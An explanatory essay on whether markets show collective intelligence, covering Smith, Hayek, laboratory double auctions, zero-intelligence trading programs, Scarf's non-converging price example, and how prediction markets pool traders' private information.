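# Markets as models of collective intelligence: how simple trading produces collective knowledge, learning and goals

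## What it means to call a market intelligent

In a market, people and organisations exchange goods and services. Most markets use money, so exchange also produces prices. Since the eighteenth century, economists have argued that markets bring about results that no buyer or seller intended or could have worked out alone. Some artificial intelligence researchers have borrowed this idea and tried to build problem-solving programs that work like markets. On both views, a market shows collective intelligence, which is the ability of a group to solve problems or adapt to change better than its members could separately.

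### Markets, prices and equilibrium

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) calls a market competitive when it has many buyers and sellers, the goods are comparable, and neither side knows more than the other. Many people in such a market are "price takers", who look at the going price and decide only how much to buy or sell.

Nobody sets the market price, but trading pushes it toward a particular level. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Market Equilibrium* gives the example of app makers who charge so much that 20 apps stay unsold. Most firms respond by cutting production. Some also cut their prices, and their rivals have to follow. The cuts stop at $6, where buyers want 30 apps and sellers offer 30. Economists call the price at which these two amounts are equal the equilibrium price. A price below $6 would create a shortage, and buyers competing for too few apps would push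 it back up.

### Smith's invisible hand

The best-known statement of the idea that selfish trade can serve an unintended end is in Adam Smith's *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). It comes from a chapter attacking the duties and bans that kept foreign goods out of Britain. Smith wanted to show that merchants would put their money to good use without a government to direct them.

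Adam Smith argued that, at equal or nearly equal profit, a merchant prefers to keep his capital close to home, where he can watch it, knows whom to trust, and knows the law if someone cheats him. Smith's example is an Amsterdam merchant who ships corn from Königsberg to Lisbon, and fruit and wine back again. The merchant pays for extra loading and unloading to bring part of the cargo through Amsterdam, where he can see it. He also looks for the line of business whose product will sell for the most, because his profit depends on it. Smith counted a country's annual revenue as the exchangeable value of everything it produces in a year, so each merchant who raises the value of his own product raises the total. In Smith's phrase, an invisible hand leads the merchant to promote "an end which was no part of his intention".

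Smith wrote that the merchant "frequently" serves society this way, a more careful claim than the slogan that grew out of it. The first theorem of welfare economics is a stricter modern counterpart. It states that, under certain assumptions, market outcomes are Pareto efficient, which means that nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. The assumptions, as listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, include stable preferences, equal access to information, no one-sided bargaining power and no effects on third parties. In practice they never strictly hold. The standard theory also relies on an imaginary auctioneer who gathers all the information about supply and demand and allows trade only at equilibrium prices, as Mark Kuperberg notes in *The Two Faces of Emergence in Economics*. Most real markets have no auctioneer, and Kuperberg regards it as an open question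 when they reach an efficient result without one.

Smith's remark about knowledge in the same chapter bears more directly on intelligence. He wrote that each person, in his "local situation", can judge much better than any statesman which business will be profitable.

### Hayek and the price of tin

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) puts local knowledge at the centre of its case against central planning. Knowledge of people's preferences, resources and techniques is scattered among separate people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces. If one mind had all of it, finding the best use of the resources would be a matter of pure logic. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. An arbitrageur, who buys a commodity where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive, knows of a price gap that may close within days. A planning board cannot collect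 such facts as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters.

Hayek concluded that the person on the spot must make the decisions. But that person knows his own surroundings and almost nothing about the rest of the economy, which leaves the question of how much more he needs to know.

Hayek used tin to show how little traders need to know to respond to a change in supply or demand. If a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or one of its sources fails, tin users do not need to know which has happened. They need to know only that some of their tin would now earn more elsewhere, and they can learn this from a higher price. The few people who know of the new demand switch tin towards it, and others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to the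 substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those substitutes, and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using tin more sparingly, though perhaps only a handful of them know why.

Hayek compared this outcome with the one a single mind holding all the information might have reached. Even that mind, he noted, would attach a number to every scarce resource, summing up how much depended on it, and adjust its plans by those numbers instead of rethinking the whole economy after each small change. Prices do for many people what those numbers would do for the single mind. This is the article's best reason for comparing a market with a mind.

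The tin story is a thought experiment, and Hayek reported no data on how tin users behaved in an actual shortage. He also claimed less than some of his admirers do. In his account, the adjustments are probably never perfect, people merely "move in the right direction", and the mechanism works less well as prices grow more rigid. We can find out how close real trading comes to the single mind's answer only by measuring it.

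### Emergence, self-organisation and cognitive synergy

In Hayek's account, nobody designed the price system; people stumbled on it and learned to use it. One term that complex-systems researchers use for this kind of order is emergence. *Emergence in complex networks of simple agents* (Green, 2023) defines it as the appearance in a system of patterns, properties or behaviours that are not evident in its individual components.

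The economist Thomas Schelling's 1978 analysis of how neighbourhoods form is a simple example. In Kuperberg's version, dots of two colours are scattered at random over a grid. Each dot has eight neighbours and moves if fewer than three of them share its colour. At the start, about half of a typical dot's neighbours match it, and 72.1% of the dots have enough matching neighbours to stay. Once every dot has enough, more than 80% of neighbours match. Mild individual preferences have produced heavy segregation, although no rule in the model requires it.

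Green uses the term "self-organisation" for processes that create order from inside a system, without anyone imposing it from outside. Hayek's *Kinds of Order in Society* (reprinted in 1981) gives a simple example. When someone pours iron filings on a sheet of paper and holds a magnet underneath, the filings arrange themselves into a figure. An observer can predict its general shape but not where each filing will lie. Hayek saw the market as the same kind of order, except that it must form again every day as circumstances change.

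Neither word implies intelligence. Iron filings solve no problem, and it is hard to name one that Schelling's dots solve, apart from reaching positions where they no longer move. Green uses a separate term, emergent intelligence, for groups of simple agents that solve problems collectively. A market has to belong to this narrower class for the comparison with a mind to be worth making.

The term "cognitive synergy" comes from research on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Pei Wang and Ben Goertzel, in *Introduction: What Is the Matter Here?*, describe AGI as research that treats intelligence as a general-purpose capability. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) uses the term to mean that several mental processes run the same system and help one another past bottlenecks. He credits the principle to earlier work on his own AGI design, OpenCog. On this view, a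 general intelligence needs different ways of creating knowledge for different kinds of memory: facts, skills, past episodes, attention and intentions. Each way has to deal with its own rapidly growing set of possibilities. For example, a reasoning process that faces too many chains of inference might get unstuck with help from a process that recalls similar cases. In Goertzel's formal version, two processes are synergetic, roughly, when working through the other one takes less effort than continuing alone.

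For markets, the term must be broadened to mean a gain in knowledge or problem-solving that arises only when parts are combined and can't be credited to any one part. This extension needs justifying, because Goertzel's processes cooperate to control one system, while rival buyers of tin do not cooperate and have no common system to control. But traders still help each other in a similar way, since the person on the spot is stuck without wider knowledge that the rest of the economy has, the rest of the economy is stuck without his, and trade gets both further than either could get alone.

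### Two readings of "model"

Calling markets a model of collective intelligence can mean two things. The first is a description of what real markets do, which has to be tested against evidence about actual trading. Hayek intended his account that way. He compared prices to the dials that an engineer watches and insisted that the comparison was "more than a metaphor".

A market can also be a template for building something. Builders of artificial economies, in which programs trade with one another inside a single machine, use it this way. Their approach resembles the nature-inspired algorithms that Green surveys, which recast a problem so that imitating a natural process will solve it. Genetic algorithms, the best known, copy the way mutation and recombination help a population adapt. They handle badly specified problems well, but they usually find answers that are only near the best, and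 a whole population can settle on one answer too early. Green also warns that a supposedly new algorithm often turns out to be an existing method described in natural imagery, a warning that seems fair for markets too.

Evidence for one reading gives little support to the other. Researchers have used genetic algorithms to balance energy, economics and environment in farm production, and those results would hold regardless of what biologists discovered about wild populations. Similarly, Hayek could be right that the price of tin conveys its scarcity, even if a program built as a market performs worse than an ordinary search method.

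### Three claims and their tests

People who call markets intelligent may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that a market solves problems that none of its members could solve. In a laboratory, an experimenter can test this by choosing a problem with a known best answer, such as who should get the remaining tin, and giving each trader only some of the facts. He then computes the answer from all the facts, as Hayek's imagined single mind would. The claim holds if the market's result comes near that answer and beats what any trader could have done with his own facts. The experimenter should also make sure that no single well-informed trader moved the price alone, because then the market only relayed one person's knowledge. The test is much harder to run in a real economy because, as Hayek argued, nobody holds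 all the facts needed to check the result.

A stronger claim is that the market learns, which takes more than adapting. When a tin shortage raises the price and people use less tin, the market has adapted. If the same shortage returns a year later and the market responds no better, it has learned nothing. A market that learns must do better on later problems than on comparable earlier ones, and some lasting trace of its past results must explain the improvement. If that trace is only in the traders' memories, then the learning happened in the traders rather than in the market. A lasting shift of money from traders who judged badly to traders who judged well would be a better candidate, because it changes the market itself.

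In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, one participant thought that solving problems and learning from the past were together enough to call a market an optimization process. Another used a looser criterion, that the system as a whole produces "highly nonrandom outcomes". A market could meet either criterion without wanting anything. The boldest claim, that a market has goals of its own, does seem to require that it want something, and the claim can't be tested until the person making it defines "goal".

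### Three senses of "goal"

In the broadest sense, a goal is any quantity that a system's behaviour happens to maximise. One participant in the LessWrong discussion was happy to count water flowing downhill as an optimisation process. An opponent replied that a rise in a nation's output from year to year does not show that the nation is maximising output. A third participant proposed a stricter condition, "retargetability", meaning that the same mechanism can be directed towards a different goal. Natural selection drives a population in a new direction when its environment changes, and a rational agent chooses different actions when it is trained to have different tastes. It is harder to see what it would mean to give flowing water a new "downhill". His critic answered that one can reshape the surface, and that retargetability was his own addition to the concept. The condition is still useful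 for markets because it replaces an argument over words with an experiment, in which one changes what the buyers want and sees whether the same trading rules lead the market to a different outcome.

A goal can also be a state that a system restores after a disturbance. Smith described one in *Of the Natural and Market Price of Commodities*, an earlier chapter of the same book. In his account, every good has a natural price, just enough to pay the ordinary rates of rent, wages and profit, and market prices are "continually gravitating" towards it. This price is set by costs, so it is not quite the modern equilibrium price. A public mourning, for example, makes black cloth scarce and expensive. If too little of a good continues to reach the market, high returns draw in more land, labour and capital until the price falls back. If too much arrives, landlords and labourers withdraw some of their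 land and labour, and the price rises. Smith wrote that the industry supplying a good "naturally aims" at bringing the right quantity to market, yet each step of his explanation relies on somebody's private interest, and none of those people is aiming at the natural price. An emergent goal is an end state that a system reaches and returns to though no member aims at it. The test is whether the price returns after being pushed up or down. Smith knew this could take a long time. A dyer with a secret process can keep his price high for life, and a monopoly can do so for as long as the regulations behind it last.

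A marble in a bowl also passes that test, since it returns to the bottom after every push, yet it neither solves problems nor learns. A market's emergent goal is therefore no sign of greater intelligence than its problem-solving. The claim that a market has a goal is stronger than the other two claims only if "goal" means an aim that the system represents and acts on. Goertzel formalises this sense. His "goal-seeking agent" receives goals as an input separate from its perceptions and rewards, and each goal is a function that assigns a reward to a history of events. To show that a market has such a goal, one would have to find the part of it that represents the aim, alter that part without changing the traders' own aims, and see the market's behaviour change to match. Hayek held that spontaneous orders, unlike organisations, do not serve set ends, so he would have expected the search to fail.

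## How prices coordinate traders who know only their own costs

Since the 1940s, economists have used laboratory markets to test whether traders can together solve a problem that none could solve alone. Traders usually come close to the best result in markets with one good, where even programs that bid at random do surprisingly well, but this is harder in markets with many goods.

### A double auction, step by step

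Most of these experiments use a continuous double auction, a simplified version of the trading on stock and commodity exchanges. Buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asks at any time. Everyone sees the highest bid and the lowest ask, and any new bid must be higher than that bid and any new ask lower than that ask. A trade takes place as soon as a bid equals or exceeds an ask, at whichever of the two prices was announced first.

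Suppose four buyers each want one unit of a good, which they value at 10, 8, 6 and 4. Four sellers can each supply one unit, at costs of 3, 5, 7 and 9. A trade creates a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only divides that gain between them. The total gain is largest, at 10, when the buyers at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers at 3 and 5. Any single price between 6 and 7 would produce this result, because only those four traders would want to trade at that price. But no trader can calculate such a price, because each knows only their own value or cost.

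Trading might open with Seller 9 (whose cost is 9) asking 12 and Buyer 6 bidding 4. Seller 5 undercuts with an ask of 8, and Buyer 8 raises the bid to 5.50. Then Seller 3 asks 6.50 and Buyer 10 accepts. They gain 7 between them and leave. Suppose bidding then starts afresh and Buyer 8 offers 6.20. Buyer 6 would lose by topping that and Seller 7 would lose by accepting it, but Seller 5 can profitably accept, which adds 3 to the total gain. No price would suit both a remaining buyer and a remaining seller, so trading stops with the total gain at its maximum of 10.

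Trading can also fall short of the largest possible total gain. If Buyer 10 is impatient and accepts an ask of 8 from Seller 7, Buyer 8 may then trade with Seller 3, and Buyer 6 with Seller 5. All six are better off, but the three trades produce gains of 3, 5 and 1, a total of 9, while the best two trades would produce 10. Allocative efficiency, the share of the largest possible total gain that a market realises, is therefore 90%. The total is 1 lower because the extra trade brings in a buyer who values the good at 6 and a seller whose cost is 7.

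Much worse mismatches are possible even when no one trades at a loss. If Buyer 10 trades with Seller 9, Buyer 8 with Seller 7, and so on, every pair gains 1 and efficiency is 40%. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives a similar example with five units on each side, where the pairs gain 5 out of a possible 15. The double auction makes such pairings less likely because only the best bid and the best ask count. Buyers with high values can afford high bids, and sellers with low costs can afford low asks, so they tend to find partners first. As they leave, the range of possible prices narrows. In the example, it shrinks from between 3 and 10 to between 5 and 8 once Buyer 10 and Seller 3 have gone.

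### Vernon Smith's classroom markets

The economist Edward Chamberlin ran an early market experiment in 1948, in which buyers and sellers walked around the room and haggled in pairs. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, by Gjerstad and Shachat, reports that prices were volatile and the traders captured only part of the available gains. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Vernon Smith instead had students call out their bids and asks to the whole room. They also traded for several periods with the same values and costs, so they could learn from the previous period.

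Each student received a card with a private number on it, the most a buyer could pay or the least a seller could accept. Most of the students were undergraduates, and at first Smith paid them nothing. In the first of the ten experiments, the cards allowed prices from $0.75 to $3.25, and the equilibrium price was $2.00. Actual prices stayed between $1.70 and $2.25. Their typical distance from the equilibrium fell from 11.8% of the equilibrium price in the first period to 3.5% in the fifth. The fourth period was the only one in which a buyer and a seller who should have been priced out traded, and it had seven trades instead of the predicted six.

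Prices moved strongly towards equilibrium in eight of the ten experiments. In one, with a class of graduate students, they stayed within 1% of it from the second period on. Smith then gave the buyers new cards with higher values. Prices overshot the new equilibrium of $3.45, averaging $3.68, before falling to $3.52 in the next period. During this adjustment, two sellers whose costs were above the new equilibrium price made sales.

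In the first of the two failures, every seller had the same cost, $3.10, which was therefore the equilibrium price. Sellers would have earned nothing at that price, and they held out for about 20 cents more, even after demand fell. When Smith later repeated the design with real money, including five cents for each completed trade, every trade in the third period was at $3.10. In the other failure, he let only sellers announce prices, as in a shop. Buyers who had overpaid in the first period refused high asking prices afterwards. Prices stayed below equilibrium for the rest of that test and became more scattered after the second period. They moved back towards equilibrium as soon as Smith let buyers bid again.

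Smith concluded that even a small market tends towards equilibrium if every bid, ask and trade is public and the traders do not collude. He also wrote that he could not imagine a real market approaching equilibrium without learning.

### Traders who bid at random

Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested that belief in 1993 with traders that could not learn. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the idea came from a program-trading course he taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the 1987 stock market crash. His students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one written by their teacher. He and Gode wrote one whose strategy was a single line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random price between zero and its value. The program had no memory and was not designed to maximise profit. When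 twelve copies traded with one another, efficiency was around 99%, about the same as when the students traded by hand. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, and found many, but none that changed the result.

Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes their published experiment, which compared three kinds of trader under five patterns of supply and demand. Every market had twelve traders, divided into buyers and sellers, who could each trade several units but knew only their own values or costs. One group were graduate business students. The other two were zero-intelligence traders, programs that bid at random. The "constrained" version could not make an offer that would lose it money, while the "unconstrained" version picked any whole number from 1 to 200.

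| Traders | How they chose prices | Efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business students | By their own judgement | Close to 99% | Settled quickly near equilibrium |
| Constrained random programs | At random, but never at a loss | Close to 99% | Scattered, but drifted towards equilibrium in each period |
| Unconstrained random programs | At random | About 90% at best | Did not settle |

The fairly high efficiency of the unconstrained programs depends heavily on the supply and demand curves that the experimenters chose. Traders who ignore losses will keep trading until no units are left. In the example with four buyers and four sellers, all four units would change hands, for a total gain of 4 out of a possible 10, regardless of who traded with whom. If the highest-cost sellers had even higher costs, the total could be negative.

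Profits in the student markets, however, tended weakly to move closer over time to what each trader would have earned at the equilibrium price, while the profits of the constrained random traders showed no such trend. Ladley reports a suggestion that memory or strategy must explain the difference. Learning may therefore affect how the gains from trade are divided more than how large they are.

### How much credit the rules deserve

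Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency came mainly from the auction's rules and much less from the traders' motives and intelligence. They later traced inefficiency to three causes. Traders may make deals that lose them money, they may miss profitable deals, or traders who should have been priced out may displace those who should have traded. Refusing bad offers prevents losses, and repeated rounds of bidding make missed deals less likely. Public quotes and priority for the best price help prevent displacement.

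They also used a mathematical model to check that the high efficiency was not a fluke. The model has one buyer who values the good at 1, one seller who can supply it at no cost, and any number of outsiders with lower values or higher costs. All of them make random bids and asks that cannot lose them money, and the market then matches the highest bid with the lowest ask. Even with infinitely many outsiders, expected efficiency never falls below about 80%. An outsider who is likely to win must have a value or cost close to that of the trader he displaces, so little efficiency is lost when he wins.

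Gjerstad and Shachat reject the conclusion that the auction rules were mainly responsible for the market's efficiency. Gode and Sunder had treated the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. An exchange can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than he has. But it has no reason to stop him from bidding more than the good is worth to him, and it couldn't, because it doesn't know that value. Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the ban on losses is individual rationality built into the traders. They are right, and this matters because the ban is the only difference between the two kinds of random program. "Zero intelligence" is a misleading name for a trader that knows what a good is worth to it and never overpays. But the auction rules still matter, because the 40% example contains no losing trades, so something other than the ban must keep the market from that outcome.

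*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari, 2011), a replication of Gode and Sunder's work, shows how much efficiency depends on the details of the trading rules. In Gode and Sunder's simulations, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, which they had mentioned as a simplification. LiCalzi and colleagues simulated 200 constrained random traders with and without this rule. Without it, each trader got only one random quote for the whole session, and average efficiency fell from 91% to 49.7%. Every run with the rule was more efficient than any run without it.

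The rule matters so much because it gives a random trader another chance after a bad draw. A person whose bid is too low can see this and raise it on their own. So part of the auction's apparent effect in the simulation comes from replacing an adjustment that people would make themselves.

### When random traders miss the price

Dave Cliff and Bruten disputed the claim about prices in *Zero is Not Enough*. They showed that the average price among random traders can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are not roughly mirror images of each other, and that probability theory can predict the size of the gap. Vernon Smith's market with identical sellers shows why. If every seller has a cost of $3.10 and never sells at a loss, every trade must be at $3.10 or more. Random asks will mostly be higher, so the average price will be too, and the traders will repeat the error every day because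 they remember nothing. Smith's students reached exactly $3.10 once he paid them.

The random traders in that market could still be perfectly efficient, since anyone who should be priced out could trade only at a loss. So a market can allocate goods correctly even when its prices are wrong. This is a serious problem for Hayek's argument, because his tin users have to act on the price alone, and they can learn little about how scarce tin is from a price that swings at random.

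Random traders produce noisy prices even when the supply and demand curves suit them. Gjerstad and Shachat found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for constrained random traders and 1.70 for people. They ask whether anyone would say that the price of wheat had converged if the day's first three buyers paid $624, $371 and $736 for a contract and the last happened to pay $514, close to equilibrium.

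Adding a little learning to trading programs makes a large difference. Gjerstad's own program uses past bids to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected profit. Its median standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as for people. Cliff designed a program called "zero-intelligence plus", which adjusts its profit margin in response to recent quotes and trades.

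These programs were soon competing with one another and with people. In the early 1990s the Santa Fe Institute sponsored a tournament in which trading programs shared $10,000 according to their profits, and one of the simpler strategies won. In 2001 a team at IBM put adaptive programs and people into the same double auction, and the programs consistently earned more. Cliff's (2008) lecture slides in *Market-Based Systems* also mention software that could "consistently beat human traders". Markets made up only of people already capture nearly all the possible gains, so a program that earns much more than people do is probably taking a larger share of about the same total rather than coordinating better.

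### Many goods at once

All of these experiments involved a single good, with values that stayed fixed during a trading period. In Hayek's tin example, prices have to settle in many connected markets at once.

The standard model of how prices coordinate traders comes from the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras. In it, an imaginary auctioneer calls out a price for every good and adds up what people would buy and sell at those prices. He raises a good's price if demand exceeds supply, lowers it if supply exceeds demand, and calls out the new prices. Nobody trades until supply equals demand for every good. Economists call this process *tâtonnement*, French for groping.

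Vernon Smith tested a one-good version of Walras's rule on his own data and found a better fit with a rule in which prices respond to the profits that traders would like to make at the current price but cannot all get. But later experiments have broadly supported Walras's rule, and most theory about multiple markets still uses it.

Simple price adjustment reaches equilibrium if all goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one never reduces demand for another, as with tea and coffee. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), a proposal for building AI systems as internal markets, cites a proof of this. The adjustment works because the good most overpriced relative to its equilibrium price never has a shortage, so its price is never raised further.

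Many goods are not like this. People use printers with ink, so a higher price for one reduces demand for the other. As Sunder notes, Herbert Scarf proved in 1960 that the auctioneer can fail to find equilibrium even in simple economies. Scarf's best-known example has three people and three goods, A, B and C. Each person owns one unit of a different good. The owner of A wants A and B in equal amounts, the owner of B wants B and C in equal amounts, and the owner of C wants C and A in equal amounts. If all three prices are equal, each person sells half a unit and buys half a unit of the other good they want, and supply equals demand for every good.

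Now suppose that A costs 2 while B and C still cost 1. The owner of A has 2 to spend, and one unit each of A and B costs 3, so he wants two-thirds of a unit of each. The owner of B wants half a unit each of B and C. The owner of C has only 1 to spend on goods that together cost 3, so he wants a third of a unit of each. Total demand is then:

- for A, 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, exactly the supply;
- for B, 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, a shortage;
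- for C, 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, a surplus.

The auctioneer doesn't change the price of A, although it is the one that is too high. He raises the price of B and lowers the price of C. This creates a surplus of A, so its price starts to fall while B's keeps rising. B becomes the most expensive good, then C, then A again.

A short calculation shows that the cycle never converges to equilibrium. If each price changes continuously at a rate equal to demand minus supply, the sum of the squared prices and the product of the three prices both stay constant in this economy. When prices start at 2, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6 and their product is 2. The three prices can never become equal, as equilibrium requires, because each would have to be √2 to keep the sum of squares at 6, and their product would then be about 2.83, not 2.

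In 2004, Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues tested whether prices in Scarf's economy would still fail to settle when people traded through double auctions, without the theory's imaginary auctioneer. Average prices circled the equilibrium in the direction that the price-adjustment rule predicted. When the experimenters distributed the goods among the traders in a way that should make prices converge, prices converged. Double auctions work well for one good, but they don't guarantee equilibrium when several goods depend on one another.

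Ladley describes a study in which random traders exchanged two goods and reached efficient allocations close to the competitive equilibrium. But in another study, efficiency fell when random traders had to trade in several linked markets.

### Whether equilibrium is too hard to compute

An auctioneer could try to calculate the right prices directly instead of groping for them by trial and error. For some broad classes of economies, however, computer scientists know of no method that remains fast enough to be practical as the numbers of goods and traders grow. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call the calculation "non-trivial and often intractable", and their design for an internal market with many goods assumes that an effective routine for it exists.

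These hardness results show that equilibrium prices can exist and still be hard to find, but they concern the worst cases. Finding the prices is easy in some economies, including many where all goods are gross substitutes. Still, the results undermine the idea that prices must reach equilibrium. If no computer could find the equilibrium of some large economy in a reasonable time, its traders probably could not be relied on to find it either.

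In *The Complexity of Exchange* (2005), Robert Axtell replies that real traders do a different and easier computation. They meet in pairs or small groups and make any exchange that benefits everyone involved, at whatever price they agree on, so no one has to find a single set of prices that balances every market at once. Axtell argued that the work this requires grows at a manageable rate and that the process always settles down. LiCalzi and colleagues cite a related theorem from 1975, which shows that even random traders who never accept a loss will reach a Pareto-efficient allocation if they can resell without limit and their trades do not affect outsiders.

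Resale would have repaired the mismatch among the four buyers and four sellers, but it also allows price bubbles, and the laboratory markets mostly ruled it out. Suppose that Buyer 10 paid 8, Buyer 8 paid 5, and Buyer 6 paid 5.50. Buyer 6 then holds a unit worth 6 to him, while Seller 7 has given up one worth 7. If Seller 7 buys a unit back from Buyer 6 at 6.50, both are better off and the total gain rises from 9 to 10. Resale does not, however, divide that gain as an equilibrium price would. Buyer 6 and Seller 7 would have earned nothing at an equilibrium price, which lies between 6 and 7, but with resale they keep 2.50 of the 10.

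## How prices pool knowledge, and when the whole knows more than its parts

The students in Vernon Smith's classroom markets each knew exactly what a unit was worth to them. People who buy shares or bet on elections are less certain, because what they buy pays every final holder the same amount, and that amount depends on facts scattered among many people. Hayek's tin users could respond to a higher price without knowing the reason for it, but traders in these markets try to work out the reason, since it may be something another trader knows. If they succeed, the price pools knowledge that none of them had alone. Markets do this well with some kinds of knowledge, but they can fail completely when separate facts are useful only in combination.

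### How a trade reveals what a trader knows

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if some event happens. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) describes a small market in which three traders bet on whether a company will make a profit of more than a million. In the easiest version, the answer is Yes if sales pass a million in at least two of three countries, A, B and C. There is an even chance of this in each country, and each trader knows the result for one country. A Yes share pays £1 if the answer is Yes and nothing if it is No, so traders can read its price as the probability of a Yes.

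The trader who knows about A goes first. Sales there passed a million, so the answer is Yes unless both of the other countries fell short. He puts the chance of Yes at 0.75 and buys Yes shares until they cost £0.75. If sales in A had been poor, he would have stopped at £0.25. Everyone knows the rules, so everyone can tell from the price what happened in A. The trader who knows about B knows that sales passed a million there too. Two countries are enough for a Yes, so he buys until the price is close to £1. The trader who knows about C has nothing to add.

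These traders do not have to find partners. They deal with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. Galanis used a version designed by the economist Robin Hanson, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders hold q_Y Yes shares and q_N No shares in total, the price of a Yes share is

e^(ηq_Y) / (e^(ηq_Y) + e^(ηq_N)),

where η controls how quickly the price moves. Galanis set η to 0.01. With that setting, a trader who moves the price from p to p′ gains 100 × ln(p′/p) pounds if the answer is Yes. Starting from a price of 0.5, the trader who knows about A buys 110 shares for £69. They pay out £110, so he makes £41, and the trader who knows about B then makes £29. Someone who cares only about his current trade expects to earn most by moving the price exactly to his own estimate, which is why the others can read that estimate from the price.

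They can do so only if he understood the market and traded on what he knew. A price that moves for some other reason will mislead them. Galanis cites a field experiment in which Rasooly and Rozzi randomly pushed prices up or down in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days.

### Plott and Sunder's three designs

Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder gave human traders a problem of this kind in *Rational expectations and the aggregation of diverse information in laboratory security markets* (1988). The traders used a double auction to trade securities whose payoff depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had occurred. When the state was X, the experimenters told half the traders "not Y" and the other half "not Z". Each trader still faced two possibilities, but anyone with both clues could infer X.

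A made-up example shows how trading can combine the clues. Suppose the three states are equally likely and a security pays 300 in X, 100 in Y and 200 in Z. A trader who has heard "not Y" expects 250, the average of 300 and 200. A trader who has heard "not Z" expects only 200, but sees others bidding close to 250. If the state were Y, the other half of the traders would have heard "not X", and none of them would pay more than 150. The trader who heard "not Z" can therefore conclude that the state is X and the security is worth 300.

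Plott and Sunder compared three market designs. In theory, traders who inferred everything they could from prices would have reached the right answer in all three. The markets reached it in only two, one with a single security that paid every trader the same amount and one with three securities that each paid out in only one state. They failed when a single security paid different amounts to different traders.

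The failure makes sense, because a high bid in that market is ambiguous. It might come from someone with good news or from someone whose payoff is unusually high. Bids are much easier to interpret when each state has its own security. Anyone who has heard "not Y" will sell the Y security at any price above zero, and anyone who has heard "not Z" will do the same with the Z security, so only the X security keeps its value.

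*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) calls the 1988 study the crucial evidence that a market can identify a state no trader knows with certainty. The successful designs do support the modest claim that a market can solve a problem none of its members could. Later experiments showed how much this depends on conditions. Forsythe and Lundholm found in 1990 that traders pool information more reliably when they have experience of the market and all know how the payoffs work. Page and Siemroth (2021), whom Galanis cites, analysed 664 experimental markets from five studies and found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

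### The Grossman-Stiglitz paradox

Experimenters usually give traders their clues for free. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to pay for research, and Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this rules out a perfectly informative price. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that prices reveal everything any trader knows.
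2. A trader spends £10 on researching a company. The share price already reflects what he has learned by the time he trades, so he earns no more from trading than someone who looked at the price for free.
3. He is £10 worse off than that person, so he stops doing research, and so does everyone else.
4. The price now has nothing to reveal. A single trader who did the research would know more than the market and could profit from it, so a market without research cannot last either.

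Grossman and Stiglitz avoided the paradox by adding noise. In their model, prices sometimes move for reasons unrelated to what a security is worth, as when people sell because they need cash. Traders who haven't done the research therefore can't be sure that a falling price means bad news, and those who have can profit from what they learned. More people do research until the extra profit just covers its cost. The price then reveals only part of what the researchers know.

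Some evidence from real prediction markets is consistent with this. Galanis reports that Bossaerts and colleagues (2024) found that informed traders were a small minority, that only they earned the profits an informed trader should earn, and that markets with such traders produced better forecasts. But the paradox cannot explain the missing private information in the laboratory, because the traders there had paid nothing for it.

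Another solution is for someone outside the market to pay for the research, as the operator of Hanson's market maker does. If the price starts at 0.5 and ends at the right answer, the operator loses about £69 to the traders as a group at Galanis's setting, whatever path the price took, and gets the answer in return. The traders are also paid at the right time, because each buys before the price fully reflects what he knows. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) study a market in which traders can acquire extra signals, and Galanis reports that its prices become more accurate as the signals become cheaper.

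### Two facts that are useless apart

Even free information may never reach the price. Suppose Ann and Bob each privately see one bit, a 0 or 1 set by a separate fair coin toss, and they trade a security that pays £1 if the two bits differ. Whichever bit Ann sees, there is a 0.5 chance that Bob's is different and the security pays. The same is true for Bob.

The security is therefore worth £0.50 to both of them whatever they see. Neither has a reason to move the price from £0.50, so they learn nothing however long they trade. They could work out the security's value immediately by showing each other their bits. Averaging their opinions would not help because, as *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) points out, no way of combining people's beliefs can produce more information than the beliefs contain.

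Now suppose that Bob's bit is 1 with probability 0.7, and that both of them know this.

| What the security is worth to | Both bits fair | Bob's bit is 1 with probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, if she sees 0 | £0.50 | £0.70 |
| Ann, if she sees 1 | £0.50 | £0.30 |
| Bob, whatever he sees | £0.50 | £0.50 |

Ann's trade now reveals her bit. If she moves the price to £0.70, Bob knows that she saw a 0, compares it with his own bit and moves the price to £1 or £0. If Bob has to trade first, he leaves the price at £0.50 and waits for Ann, because he still can't infer anything about the answer from his bit alone. Either way, the price ends up at the correct value.

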